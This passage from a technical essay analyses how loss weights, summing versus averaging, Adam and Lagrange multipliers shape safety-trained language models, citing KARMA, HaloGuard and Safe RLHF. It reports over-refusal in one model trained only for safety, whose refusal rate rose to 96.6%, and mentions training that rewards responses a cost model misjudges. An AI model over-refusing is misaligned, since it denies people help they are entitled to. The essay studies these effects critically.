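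Developers often skip this step and train token-level detectors on whole-response labels, a mismatch that *ADTGuard* (2026) describes. KARMA's loss, as printed, doesn't include even a whole-response label, since its only safety label is for the request.

Token labels can also fail if the examples are too uniform. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) trained a token detector on 478,532 responses. Only 2.2% of the unsafe responses began with safe text, and the rest were harmful from the first token. The detector learned to rely mostly on the prompt instead of the response. When tested on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right.

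They then trained a copy of the model on 106,043 new responses. Half of these were unsafe, and 51.2% of the unsafe ones started out safe. They averaged the copy's parameters with the original's, and the average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

Their loss also weights individual tokens. Tokens within 16 positions of the point where a response turns harmful count five times as much as others in the first phase and three times as much in the second, where these points are 23 times as common. In a 200-token response that turns harmful halfway through, the 33 tokens in this window make up 16.5% of the total weight without the multiplier, 50% with a multiplier of five and 37% with a multiplier of three. Because the formula divides by the total weight, the multiplier shifts weight between tokens without inflating the whole term.

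### Sums and averages

KARMA's formulas don't divide by the number of tokens. The language-modelling loss and the gate penalty are sums over tokens, while the safety loss is one number per request. For a 100-token answer with a loss of 1.5 nats per token, the language-modelling term is 150, and an untrained safety head adds 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, the safety term is under 0.5% of the total of the two. If the code averages over tokens instead, the language-modelling term is 1.5, and the same $\beta$ makes the safety term nearly a third of the total.

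The gate penalty could be much larger. If each token has 4,096 gate values, one for each number in LLaMA's hidden state, and they all start at 0.5, the penalty is 2,048 per token and 204,800 for the 100-token answer. Unless $\delta$ were tiny, training would mostly close the gate. Leaving out the value of $\delta$ is therefore a serious omission if Fu and colleagues used the four-term version.

In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) train a safety classifier to write an argument that the prompt is safe, another that it is unsafe, a comparison of the two, and finally a label. They average the loss separately over the reasoning, the label and the other parts, then multiply each average by its own loss weight. With equal loss weights, the label counts as much as all the reasoning, whereas an ordinary average over 300 tokens, for example,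 would give a one-token label 1/300 of the loss.

Islam and colleagues also include a contrastive term in their combined loss, which pulls the hidden states of the comparison towards those of the correct argument. The term has no temperature and only two candidates, so it always lies between 0.13 and 2.13, and this known range makes the effect of a loss weight on it predictable. They say they chose their loss weights by intuition, with little tuning. They attribute most of the benefit to the separate averaging and report that results depended little on the weights.

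### The results

Fu and colleagues tested four versions of KARMA on a private set of questions:

| Version | Accuracy | F1 | Rejection rate | Knowledge relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 71.2% | 69.8% | 2.1% | 0.642 |
| With retrieval | 82.9% | 81.5% | 4.3% | 0.819 |
| With retrieval and gate | 84.7% | 83.2% | 6.0% | 0.845 |
| Full system | 86.1% | 85.0% | 12.4% | 0.882 |

Retrieval accounts for 11.7 of the 14.9 points gained in accuracy, which is plausible, since a model answers questions about local services better when it has the relevant documents. The later gains, such as the 1.4 points from the safety-aware decoder, are harder to judge. Fu and colleagues write that the numbers are means and standard deviations over three seeds, with confidence intervals for accuracy and F1, but the table contains only single numbers. They also don't give the number of test questions. The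 95% margin on an accuracy of 86.1% would be about 3 points either way with 500 questions and 0.7 with 10,000.

It is also unclear what counts as accurate. Their formula uses true and false positives and negatives, which suits yes-or-no labels, but they don't explain how they apply it to a written answer.

Knowledge relevance is the average cosine similarity between the question and the retrieved documents. The contrastive loss directly raises this similarity for matching documents, so a higher score isn't independent evidence that the documents were more useful. The score rose when Fu and colleagues added the gate and again when they added the decoder. These parts can change the encoders' output only through training, so the increases are some evidence that the encoders were trainable and that the loss terms could interfere in them. However, they also report a score for plain LLaMA, which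 has no retrieval part, and don't explain where its documents came from.

They define the rejection rate as the share of unsafe queries that are rejected. By that definition, the full system rejects 12.4% of unsafe queries and lets the rest through. This is poor for a system built with a safety loss and two detectors. Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose moderation model, detected about a third of the unsafe prompts in *GrandGuard*, which also concern older users. The comparison is loose because those prompts are different and may be easier or harder.

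Fu and colleagues may have described the metric wrongly, and 12.4% may be the share of all queries that the system rejected. That would fit their conclusion that KARMA is much safer than the baselines. The result would be perfect if exactly 12.4% of the queries were unsafe and the system rejected only those, but if 5% were unsafe, the system must have rejected at least 7.8% of the harmless ones. Their formula is explicit, though, so one in eight is the figure to use unless they correct it.

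KARMA was not tested for over-refusal, so neither reading settles how often it refuses harmless questions. A high safety score can hide frequent over-refusal, as the Qwen Team's results show. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, rewarding only safe responses. Its safety score rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, and its refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so if the refusal rate covers all of them, the model declined at least 64% of the harmless prompts. Its scores in mathematics, coding and science barely changed. A reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals gave a safety score of 86.5% and a refusal rate of 5.3%.

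The KARMA table supports only a weak conclusion about loss weights. At one unpublished setting of the weights, adding the safety-aware decoder came with a rise in the rejection rate from 6.0% to 12.4% and no loss of accuracy, so there is no sign that the safety term badly damaged the answers. But every row adds a module, and probably its loss term too, so the table can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the module itself. The decoder's adjustment to token scores might account for the entire rise in rejections. Running the full system with $\beta = 0$ would help to separate the two effects, and running it with several positive values would show whether the size of $\beta$ matters.

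### What a reader needs to know

Such omissions are common elsewhere in machine learning. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) found that 41 (73%) of the papers it reviewed discussed tuning the proposed model, but only 14 gave the ranges they searched and 4 gave the best values.

Conferences in computational linguistics already ask for this information. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* covers the bounds of each hyperparameter, the number of training runs and the criterion for choosing among them. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for these conferences, also asks which data the authors used for tuning and whether a result comes from one run, an average or the best of several.

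Lenin and colleagues, for example, disclose that they searched over two detection thresholds, in steps of 0.025, on the test benchmarks themselves. To estimate how much this inflated the score, they chose thresholds on half of each benchmark and scored the other half, which lowered F1 from 83.6 to 83.3. This corrects only for the choice of thresholds. They had also used errors on those benchmarks to design the second round of training data, so the score on fresh data could be lower still.

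To judge a combined loss, a reader needs these facts:

- every term in the loss that the developers actually used, and whether each is a sum or an average
- the value of every loss weight, with the typical size of each term before weighting
- the temperature, number of candidates or margin inside any contrastive term
- which parameters were trainable, and which of them each term can change
- the loss weights tried, the data and score used to choose among them, and the results for the rejected settings, including zero
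- separate test results for each aim, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests counted apart
- the number of test examples and the spread across seeds

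## What a loss weight means and which compromises it can reach

A loss weight multiplies the gradient of a term in the loss, so its effect depends on how large that gradient already was. Setting $\beta = 5$ therefore doesn't mean that safety matters five times as much as fluent text.

In *AHA*, Chang, De Melo and Lukin (2025) describe a model that picks out the highlights of a video while it is still playing. They set the loss weights partly by the relative importance of each task. The loss on a frame's relevance score has a weight of 8.0, and the language-modelling loss on captions has a weight of 0.2. But relevance runs from 0 to 1, and in its usual form the relevance loss for a small error is half the error squared. An error of 0.2 therefore gives a loss of 0.02, or 0.16 after weighting. A caption token with a loss of 2 nats contributes 0.4 after weighting, which is 2.5 times as much,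 although its loss weight is 40 times smaller.

Loss values can mislead as well, since adding 100 to a loss raises its value but leaves its gradient unchanged. In the same example, the gradient at the output of the relevance head is 0.2, or 1.6 after weighting. The gradient on the logit of the correct caption token is 0.86, or 0.17 after weighting. By this measure the relevance term is about nine times as strong. The heads' parameters also affect how much of each gradient reaches the shared layers, so being sure of the balance requires measuring the gradients there.

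Chang and colleagues put a weight of 0.5 on the term that detects frames showing something new, partly because such frames are rare in a video and they want to keep the model sensitive to them. But a weight on the whole term can't correct an imbalance inside it, because it multiplies the loss on rare and common frames alike. Correcting the imbalance would take a separate weight for the rare class.

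Losses often differ in scale much more than in this example. Subedi (2026), in *Bounded Precision-Geometry Scaling for Robust Multi-Task Learning under Loss Scale Mismatch*, notes that raw losses can differ by several orders of magnitude, in which case the larger ones dominate the shared gradients.

### Sums and averages

With text, the commonest cause of such a mismatch is adding up the loss over tokens, as KARMA's formulas do. The mismatch then grows with the length of the answer. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats on every token of an answer, and an untrained safety head has a loss of 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, the safety term makes up these shares of the two together:

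| | 20-token answer | 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language-modelling loss, summed | 40 | 400 |
| Share of the safety term | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| Language-modelling loss, averaged | 2 | 2 |
| Share of the safety term | 26% | 26% |

For any one answer, the gradient of the summed loss is the gradient of the averaged loss times the number of tokens. A developer who sums would need $\beta = 20$ for the short answer and $\beta = 200$ for the long one to restore the balance that averaging gives, so no single value works for both. If KARMA's code follows its formulas, the balance set by a given $\beta$ changes with answer length.

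When a batch contains several answers, a developer can average the loss over all their tokens, or average within each answer and then across answers. Suppose one answer has 20 tokens at 3 nats each and another has 200 tokens at 1 nat each. Averaging over all 220 tokens gives 1.18 nats, and the long answer supplies 91% of those tokens. Averaging within each answer first gives 2.0 nats and weights the two answers equally, so each token of the short answer counts ten times as much as a token of the long one.

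The choice between averaging the loss by answer and by token affects how a model writes. Muennighoff, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B with a language-modelling loss and a contrastive loss so that it could both answer questions and search for documents. They report that averaging by answer biases a model towards short answers, while averaging by token usually makes answers longer. They combined the two methods by splitting each batch of 256 answers into 8 groups of 32, averaging over tokens within each group, and giving the groups equal weight. When they used 64 groups of 4 instead, which is closer to averaging by answer, the median answer became 8% shorter and the AlpacaEval score fell by seven points. AlpacaEval uses a language model as the judge, and such judges tend to prefer long answers, so some of the fall may be due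 to length rather than quality. Still, the loss weights hadn't changed, and the effect was larger than many that researchers attribute to loss weights.

Muennighoff and colleagues argue that a developer should look at the ratio of the weighted losses rather than the weights. In their chosen set-up, the contrastive term was 4.1 times the language-modelling term at the first step. They wanted it larger because the model had already learned to predict text in pretraining, but the contrastive task was new to it. The contrastive loss then fell very quickly, and both terms stayed near 1.0 for most of the training, so the ratio changed by a factor of about four while the weights stayed the same. The ratio is a better guide than the weights, but it still compares the sizes of the losses and not the sizes of their gradients.

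### Doubling a weight and doubling the data

A developer can strengthen a term by giving it more data, as with refusals in the training text. Suppose a batch contains 90 pieces of ordinary text and 10 safety examples, and the loss is the average over all 100. The text gradient has a weight of 0.9 and the safety gradient has a weight of 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. Doubling the loss weight on the safety examples changes the ratio to 4.5 to 1, as does adding ten more safety examples to the batch.

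Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, give the general form. If a share $w_i$ of the training examples comes from task $i$, the expected loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i L_i(\theta)$$

which is a combined loss with the data shares as loss weights. They used this in their own experiments on machine translation, where they varied the share of English–French examples from 10% to 90% and multiplied nothing.

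The two methods differ in gradient noise. Ten examples that each count twice give a gradient about 1.4 times as noisy as twenty different examples, if the examples are independent. The developer needs new examples to get the lower noise, because repeating the old ones is equivalent to increasing their loss weight.

The equivalence also requires a single average over the whole batch. Many combined losses average each term over its own examples, so the amount of data doesn't affect the balance between terms. Muennighoff and colleagues used 2,048 examples per batch for the contrastive term and 256 for the language-modelling term, but this did not make the contrastive term eight times as strong. The larger batch did give it more non-matches to compare, which raises a contrastive loss somewhat. With separate averages, doubling the safety examples makes the safety gradient less noisy but no larger.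 Anyone who changes the data mix should therefore check whether this changes the balance between terms.

### What the Adam optimiser does to a loss weight

With plain gradient steps, a loss weight acts as a learning rate for one term. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) shows that multiplying every loss weight by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 10. Multiplying a single loss weight by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 10 for that term only.

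Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient steps. They mostly use Adam or a close variant, which adapts the step for each parameter. Adam keeps two running averages per parameter, $m$ for recent gradients and $v$ for their squares, and then takes the step

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number, often $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages early in training, which doesn't affect the argument.) If a developer multiplies the combined loss by 10, $m$ becomes 10 times as large and $v$ 100 times. The square root of $v$ is then 10 times as large, and the factor cancels. Loss weights of 1, 1 and 0.1 therefore train almost the same model as 10, 10 and 1. Only their ratios matter.

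One small exception is that the factor does not quite cancel when gradients are so small that $\epsilon$ matters. Another arises because many developers cap the length of the gradient before Adam uses it, as Chang and colleagues do at 1.0. Scaling up the combined loss makes the gradient reach the cap on more batches, which changes how much each batch counts.

The same cancellation happens in a head that only one term trains. The gradient of the safety head's parameters comes entirely from $\beta L_{\text{safe}}$, so $\beta$ multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ for those parameters and cancels in their ratio. The head therefore learns about as fast with $\beta = 0.001$ as with $\beta = 1$, though it learns nothing with $\beta = 0$.

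Elich and colleagues checked this with a small network that had a shared body and two heads, both of which estimated depth but in different units. They compared training on the original losses with training on rescaled ones, one larger and one smaller. With the body frozen, plain gradient steps in the heads grew and shrank with the losses, while Adam's steps stayed the same. When they trained the body too, Adam's steps in the heads matched between the two runs at first, then drifted apart because the rescaling had changed the body and therefore the hidden states it sent to the heads. The cancellation also requires constant loss weights, because Adam's running averages mix gradients from before and after any change.

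In the shared layers, the loss weights do matter, but a large change in $\beta$ can have little effect over one range and a large effect over another. Suppose that at one shared parameter the language-modelling gradient is steadily 0.4 and the safety gradient steadily −0.1. The combined gradient is $0.4 - 0.1\beta$. Adam turns any steady gradient into a step of size $\eta$, so $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 3$ produce the same step at this parameter. Above $\beta = 4$, the step reverses direction. Real gradients vary from batch to batch, which makes this change more gradual as $\beta$ increases.

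With Adam, then, $\beta$ mostly affects how far the shared layers change for the safety task, and has little effect on how well the head learns to use their outputs. An accurate safety head is therefore poor evidence that the safety term had much influence on the rest of the model. In *ShieldHead*, no gradient leaves the head, but the weight $\lambda$ on the token term still matters because all three terms compete in training the same head.

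A developer can accidentally remove even this influence by giving each task its own Adam optimiser. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) points out that loss weights then have no effect, because each optimiser divides out its task's weight. The paper's experiments use separate optimisers and give each task its own learning rate instead of a loss weight.

### What a weighted sum guarantees

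A developer who varies $\beta$ gets a collection of models, some better at text and some better at recognising harm. Before choosing among them it helps to discard those that are simply worse. Take four models with these losses:

| Model | Language-modelling loss | Safety classification loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| B | 2.1 | 0.30 |
| C | 2.1 | 0.40 |
| D | 2.4 | 0.25 |

B dominates C because it predicts text equally well and is better at safety, so there is no reason to choose C. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other achievable model is better on one loss without being worse on another. If these four were the only achievable models, A, B and D would be Pareto-optimal and form the Pareto front.

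Minimising a weighted sum always gives a Pareto-optimal model, provided that every loss weight is positive. The proof is short. Let $\theta^*$ minimise $\sum_i w_i L_i$, and suppose that some other model $\theta$ dominates it. Then $L_i(\theta) \le L_i(\theta^*)$ for every loss, and for at least one loss the inequality is strict. Multiplying each inequality by its positive weight and adding them gives

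$$\sum_i w_i L_i(\theta) < \sum_i w_i L_i(\theta^*)$$

But $\theta^*$ was supposed to have the lowest weighted sum, so no such $\theta$ exists.

The proof fails if a weight is zero. When $\beta = 0$, two models with the same language-modelling loss tie, even if one is far worse at recognising harm.

Chang and colleagues cite this guarantee in defence of fixed loss weights, for losses that are "well-behaved". But it applies only at the minimum of the combined loss, which training a neural network may never reach. It also concerns losses on the training data, which can differ from losses on new requests. A Pareto-optimal model can still be bad at one of its tasks. For example, a model with the lowest achievable language-modelling loss can be Pareto-optimal even if its safety head does no better than chance.

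Two losses can sometimes be combined without making the model worse at either task. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one version of their model with only the contrastive loss, one with only the language-modelling loss, and one with both. The combined model scored 66.8 on embedding tasks, the same as the contrastive-only version, and 55.5 on writing tasks, against 55.2 for the language-modelling-only version. It trained for the same number of steps as the others, though each step took more computation. If combining two losses harms neither task, many settings of the loss weights may be acceptable, and there is not much to gain from tuning them.

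### When every compromise is within reach

The guarantee is that each set of positive weights leads to some point on the Pareto front. A developer also needs the converse, that each point on the front has weights that lead to it. Xin and colleagues state that if every loss is a convex function of the parameters, then every Pareto-optimal model minimises the weighted sum of the losses for some set of non-negative weights. A loss is convex if, for any two models, the model halfway between them in parameter space has a loss no higher than the average of theirs.

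For example, suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and two losses, $L_1 = \theta^2$, which is lowest at 0, and $L_2 = (\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. Every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is Pareto-optimal, since any change that lowers one loss raises the other. With a weight of $w$ on $L_1$ and $1-w$ on $L_2$, the weighted sum is lowest at $\theta = 1 - w$. Equal weights give $\theta = 0.5$ and losses of 0.25 each. A weight of 0.75 on $L_1$ gives $\theta = 0.25$ and losses of 0.06 and 0.56. As $w$ goes from 0 to 1, the solution passes through every compromise. Reaching $\theta = 0$ or $\theta = 1$ requires a weight of zero on one of the losses, which is why the theorem allows "non-negative" weights.

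The losses of a neural network are not convex in its parameters. Averaging the parameters of two good networks may produce a useless one, so a sweep of the loss weights is not guaranteed to reach every compromise.

### A front that bulges the wrong way

Each achievable model can be plotted as a point, with one loss on each axis. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Minimising the sum means sliding that line towards the origin until it touches the last achievable point. If the front curves towards the origin, as in the one-parameter example, that point can be anywhere on the front, depending on the weights. If the front bulges away from the origin, that point is always at one of the ends, so a sweep over the weights misses the compromises in between.

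Suppose the front is a quarter-circle, with losses $(\cos t, \sin t)$ for $t$ from 0 to 90 degrees. Every point on it is Pareto-optimal, because one loss falls whenever the other rises. The table gives the weighted sum at both ends and in the middle.

| Weight on the first loss | At (1, 0) | At (0.71, 0.71) | At (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
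| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

Along the arc, the weighted sum rises from one end and then falls towards the other, so its lowest value is at an end. Raising the weight on the first loss from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the best model from one with losses of 1 and 0 to one with losses of 0 and 1. At 0.5 the two ends tie and the middle is still worse than both, so no choice of weights gives a balanced model, although such models exist.

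In a weight sweep, the model would stay the same as $\beta$ rose and then change completely. Testing more values near the jump wouldn't help, even though the jump might make a developer think the grid was too coarse. The developer might also conclude that no compromise was possible.

We can't tell from theory how often real fronts have this shape, but Xin and colleagues found that plain weighted sums did as well as more elaborate methods on their translation tasks.

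### Minimising the worst term

There is another way of combining losses that does reach the middle. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, describe the classical version, which minimises the largest weighted loss instead of the sum:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_i \; w_i\big(L_i(\theta) - z_i\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is an ideal value for loss $i$, set slightly below the lowest value that loss can reach. On the quarter-circle, we take both ideals as zero for simplicity. With equal weights, the method minimises the larger loss, which puts the solution at 45 degrees, where both losses are 0.71. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the solution moves to losses of 0.45 and 0.89, where the two weighted losses are equal. The weights have a plain meaning in this method because, under mild conditions, the solution makes all the weighted gaps between losses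 and their ideals equal, so a loss with twice the weight of another ends up half as far from its ideal value.

Lin and colleagues cite a theorem that, for a front of any shape, a model is weakly Pareto-optimal if and only if it solves this problem for some choice of weights. "Weakly" means that no other achievable model is better on every loss, though another may be better on one loss and equal on the rest.

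The ideal values matter a lot when one of the losses is for language modelling, because that loss can't approach zero. Suppose a model has a language-modelling loss of 2.0 and a safety classification loss of 0.5. With equal weights and ideals of zero, the language-modelling loss is larger, so training targets only that loss. If the ideals are instead set to the best achievable values, say about 1.8 and 0.05, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.45, and training targets the safety loss first. Finding those values may require training a separate model for each task.

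The method's main weakness is that only the largest term has any gradient. Training improves that term until another becomes the largest, then switches, and can go back and forth for a long time. For convex problems, Lin and colleagues state that coming within $\epsilon$ of the best value takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, compared with $1/\epsilon$ for a smooth loss. For an error of 0.01, that is roughly 10,000 steps compared with 100, ignoring constants.

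Their remedy replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation:

$$\mu \log \sum_i e^{\,w_i(L_i - z_i)/\mu}$$

The number $\mu$ works like the temperature in a contrastive loss. If the weighted gaps are 0.40 and 0.30 and $\mu$ is 0.1, the larger term receives 73% of the emphasis and the smaller 27%. If $\mu$ is 0.01, the larger term receives almost all of it. In effect, the formula adjusts the loss weights at every step in favour of the term with the largest weighted gap.

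A balanced model isn't always worth this effort. A service could instead keep the two models from the ends of the quarter-circle and send each request to one of them at random. Its average losses would be 0.5 and 0.5, lower than the balanced model's 0.71 and 0.71. But each reply would come from a model that is very bad at one of the two tasks, which makes this a poor compromise for safety.

### A limit instead of a price

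A loss weight sets how much of an increase in one loss a decrease in another can offset. With $\beta = 5$ on the safety classification loss, a decrease of 0.01 in that loss offsets an increase of up to 0.05 in the language-modelling loss. Few people have an opinion on whether that trade is fair. People find it easier to set a limit, for instance on how often the model may produce harmful answers, and then ask for the most helpful model within that limit.

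The one-parameter example shows how a limit turns into a loss weight. Minimise $\theta^2$, but require that $(\theta - 1)^2$ is at most 0.16. The limit holds for $\theta$ of 0.6 or more, so the answer is 0.6. To find it by training, write

$$L = \theta^2 + \lambda\big((\theta-1)^2 - 0.16\big)$$

and let an algorithm adjust $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier. It raises $\lambda$ while the model exceeds the limit, lowers it while there is room to spare, and never lets it go below zero. Starting from zero, and adding the excess to $\lambda$ after each round of minimising, $\lambda$ goes to 0.84, 0.98, 1.07 and on towards 1.5. At 1.5 the lowest point of the combined loss is exactly $\theta = 0.6$.

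So the multiplier is a loss weight that an algorithm found. It also measures how much the other loss rises as the limit tightens. With a multiplier of 1.5, tightening the limit by 0.01 raises the other loss by about 0.015. The multiplier also adjusts to the scale of the constrained loss. If the developer measured that loss in units ten times smaller, its values and the limit would be ten times larger, the multiplier would settle at 0.15, and the model would be the same.

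Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this to language models in *Safe RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on people's judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on their judgements of harm. The cost is positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one. They wanted to maximise the reward while keeping every response's cost at or below zero.

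Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every response, so they weakened the requirement to an average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] + d \le 0$$

where $d$ is a number that the developer chooses to make the limit stricter or looser. This is a large concession. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1. With $d = 0$, the model meets the limit despite the one very harmful response.

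*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, gives the update for the multiplier:

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\lambda_{\text{old}}\,J_C$$

Here $J_C$ is the amount by which the model exceeds the limit, estimated from a moving average of recent costs, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. With $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and an excess of 0.5, the multiplier rises by about 5%. The logarithm keeps the multiplier positive. The training loss is also divided by $1 + \lambda$ so that the gradient doesn't grow along with the multiplier. At $\lambda = 3$, this gives the reward a weight of 0.25 and the cost a weight of 0.75.

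Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. After three rounds of training, the share of its responses to their test prompts that human labellers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because the researchers also collected new human judgements between rounds and, from the second round, wrote new prompts designed to expose the model's remaining weaknesses.

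Their comparison with fixed weights is more relevant. They trained models on the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, using multiples of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and the three highest each improved one aim at the expense of the other. Multiples of 1 and 2 did better, but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier when GPT-4 judged the responses.

This is a little surprising, because in a convex problem some fixed weight gives the same solution as the limit. The right weight may have been between the values tried, perhaps 1.5 or 3. Alternatively, changing the weight during training may have helped, or the front may not be convex. Training again with the weight fixed at the multiplier's final value would help distinguish these explanations. The comparison shows only that the multiplier beat a coarse grid of seven values, but that is useful in practice because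 it took one training run instead of seven.

### What a limit does not settle

On a front that bulges outwards, a plain multiplier has the same problem as a fixed weight. Suppose a developer using the quarter-circle requires the second loss to be at most 0.5. The best model that meets this limit has losses of 0.87 and 0.5. But at any moment the multiplier $\lambda$ is a loss weight, and minimising a weighted sum selects only the ends of the front. While $\lambda$ is below 1, training moves towards losses of 0 and 1, which breaks the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, training moves towards losses of 1 and 0, which is well within the limit, so $\lambda$ falls again. Training swings between the two ends and never settles on the best model.

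A multiplier can cycle even on better-behaved problems, so it is risky to keep the model from the last training step. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) is about guarantees for that final model. Its formulation uses fixed preference weights for the aims that a developer is willing to trade against each other, and multipliers for those with a hard limit.

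The model must also be able to meet the limit with room to spare. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this assumption, known as Slater's condition, to show that constrained training is a special case of training against the worst choice of weights. In the one-parameter example, a limit of 0 instead of 0.16 allows only $\theta = 1$. The combined loss is lowest at $\theta = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which gets closer to 1 as the multiplier $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it, so the multiplier would rise forever. In a language model, a limit that is too strict would make the safety term's weight keep rising, at the expense of everything else.

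Another approach keeps the weight fixed but applies it only to the excess over the limit. In the example, the added term would be $\rho \max(0, (\theta-1)^2 - 0.16)$, and any $\rho$ of 1.5 or more gives exactly $\theta = 0.6$. The developer then needs a weight that is large enough, which is easier to find than one that is exactly right. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty.

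A model can meet a limit on a sample of responses without meeting it in general. Suppose the limit on average cost is zero, and 1,000 responses have an average cost of −0.05 with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is about 0.06, so the true average could easily be above zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its limit, and requires the limit to hold with high confidence. The model in this example would fail that requirement at 95% confidence, because the upper bound on its average cost is about +0.05.

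The limit also applies to the cost model's score for a response, which can be wrong. In the third round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 85.88% of test responses as safe or unsafe. Training rewards the language model for responses that score well, including those that score well by mistake. A stricter $d$ gives some protection against small errors, but none against kinds of harm that the cost model doesn't detect.

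Developers still have to choose some loss weights, such as the fixed coefficient on Safe RLHF-V's language-modelling loss on ordinary text. They also have to decide how much harm is too much. That limit is easier to discuss than a value of $\beta$, but an average cost of −0.5 doesn't translate directly into a number of harmful answers per thousand. The limit may also change after training, when people see how the model behaves. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, so a developer can change the limit without retraining.

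## How far results move when the weights change

A developer can choose a loss weight roughly if doubling it barely changes the finished model, but needs to search carefully if accuracy drops by several points. The evidence comes from weight sweeps, which are series of training runs that differ only in a loss weight. Many published sweeps use one run per weight, so the differences they report are partly due to chance.

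### Sensitivity and noise

The sensitivity of a result to a loss weight is the change in the result per change in the weight. Since the ratio between loss weights matters more than the difference, it makes sense to count in doublings. If $M(\beta)$ is the score of a model trained with weight $\beta$, the sensitivity between two weights is

$$S = \frac{M(\beta_2)-M(\beta_1)}{\log_2(\beta_2/\beta_1)}$$

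If a score rises from 70 to 76 as a loss's weight goes from 0.1 to 0.8, which is three doublings, its sensitivity is 2 points per doubling. Doubling a weight of zero leaves it at zero, so measuring the effect of adding the loss at all requires a separate comparison between training with and without it. Sensitivity can differ between a model's scores, and the same score can be sensitive over one range of weights and flat over another.

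A change in results is meaningful only if it is larger than the noise. Some of the noise comes from the test. A score of 77% on 800 questions has a standard error of 1.5 points. When two models answer the same questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. If those make up 10% of the 800, the difference has to exceed about 2.2 points to be significant at the 95% level, or about 3.1 points if they make up 20%. The rest of the noise comes from the random seed and can be reduced only by repeating the training runs, not by lengthening the test.

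Even with one run per weight, the order of the results gives some evidence of whether the weight has an effect. If it had none, five results would fall in a predicted order only one time in 120. Another check is to count turning points, which are results higher than both neighbours or lower than both. Eight results in random order have four on average, while a smooth curve has one or none.

### A contrastive weight from 0 to 1.6

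In *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025), Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav fine-tuned Phi-3.5 Vision, a Microsoft model with 4.2 billion parameters, on visual puzzles. Each puzzle has six photographs that follow a rule, such as "a person riding a surfboard", and six that break it. The model has to write which group a thirteenth photograph belongs to, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

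The language-modelling loss trains the model to write the answer. The contrastive loss averages the images' last-layer hidden states over each group of six, then pulls the thirteenth image's hidden state towards the correct group's average and away from the other, with a temperature of 0.07. The researchers kept the language-modelling weight at 1 and tried eight contrastive weights, all with the same seed. They then repeated the sweep with a schedule that changes both weights during training.

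On 800 test puzzles, they measured the share of correct written answers and the accuracy of a probe, a simple rule that ignores the written answer and assigns the thirteenth image to the nearer average. The probe makes almost the same comparison that the contrastive loss trains, so its accuracy should change with that loss's weight if either measure does.

| Contrastive weight | Probe, constant weight | Answers, constant weight | Probe, schedule | Answers, schedule |
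|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.6 | 76.0 | | |
| 0.025 | 62.9 | 75.6 | 81.5 | 76.9 |
| 0.05 | 67.3 | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.3 |
| 0.1 | 71.8 | 77.5 | 82.0 | 76.9 |
| 0.2 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.4 | 81.0 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| 0.8 | 76.6 | 74.0 | 82.8 | 75.6 |
| 1.6 | 82.3 | 74.4 | 83.6 | 68.9 |

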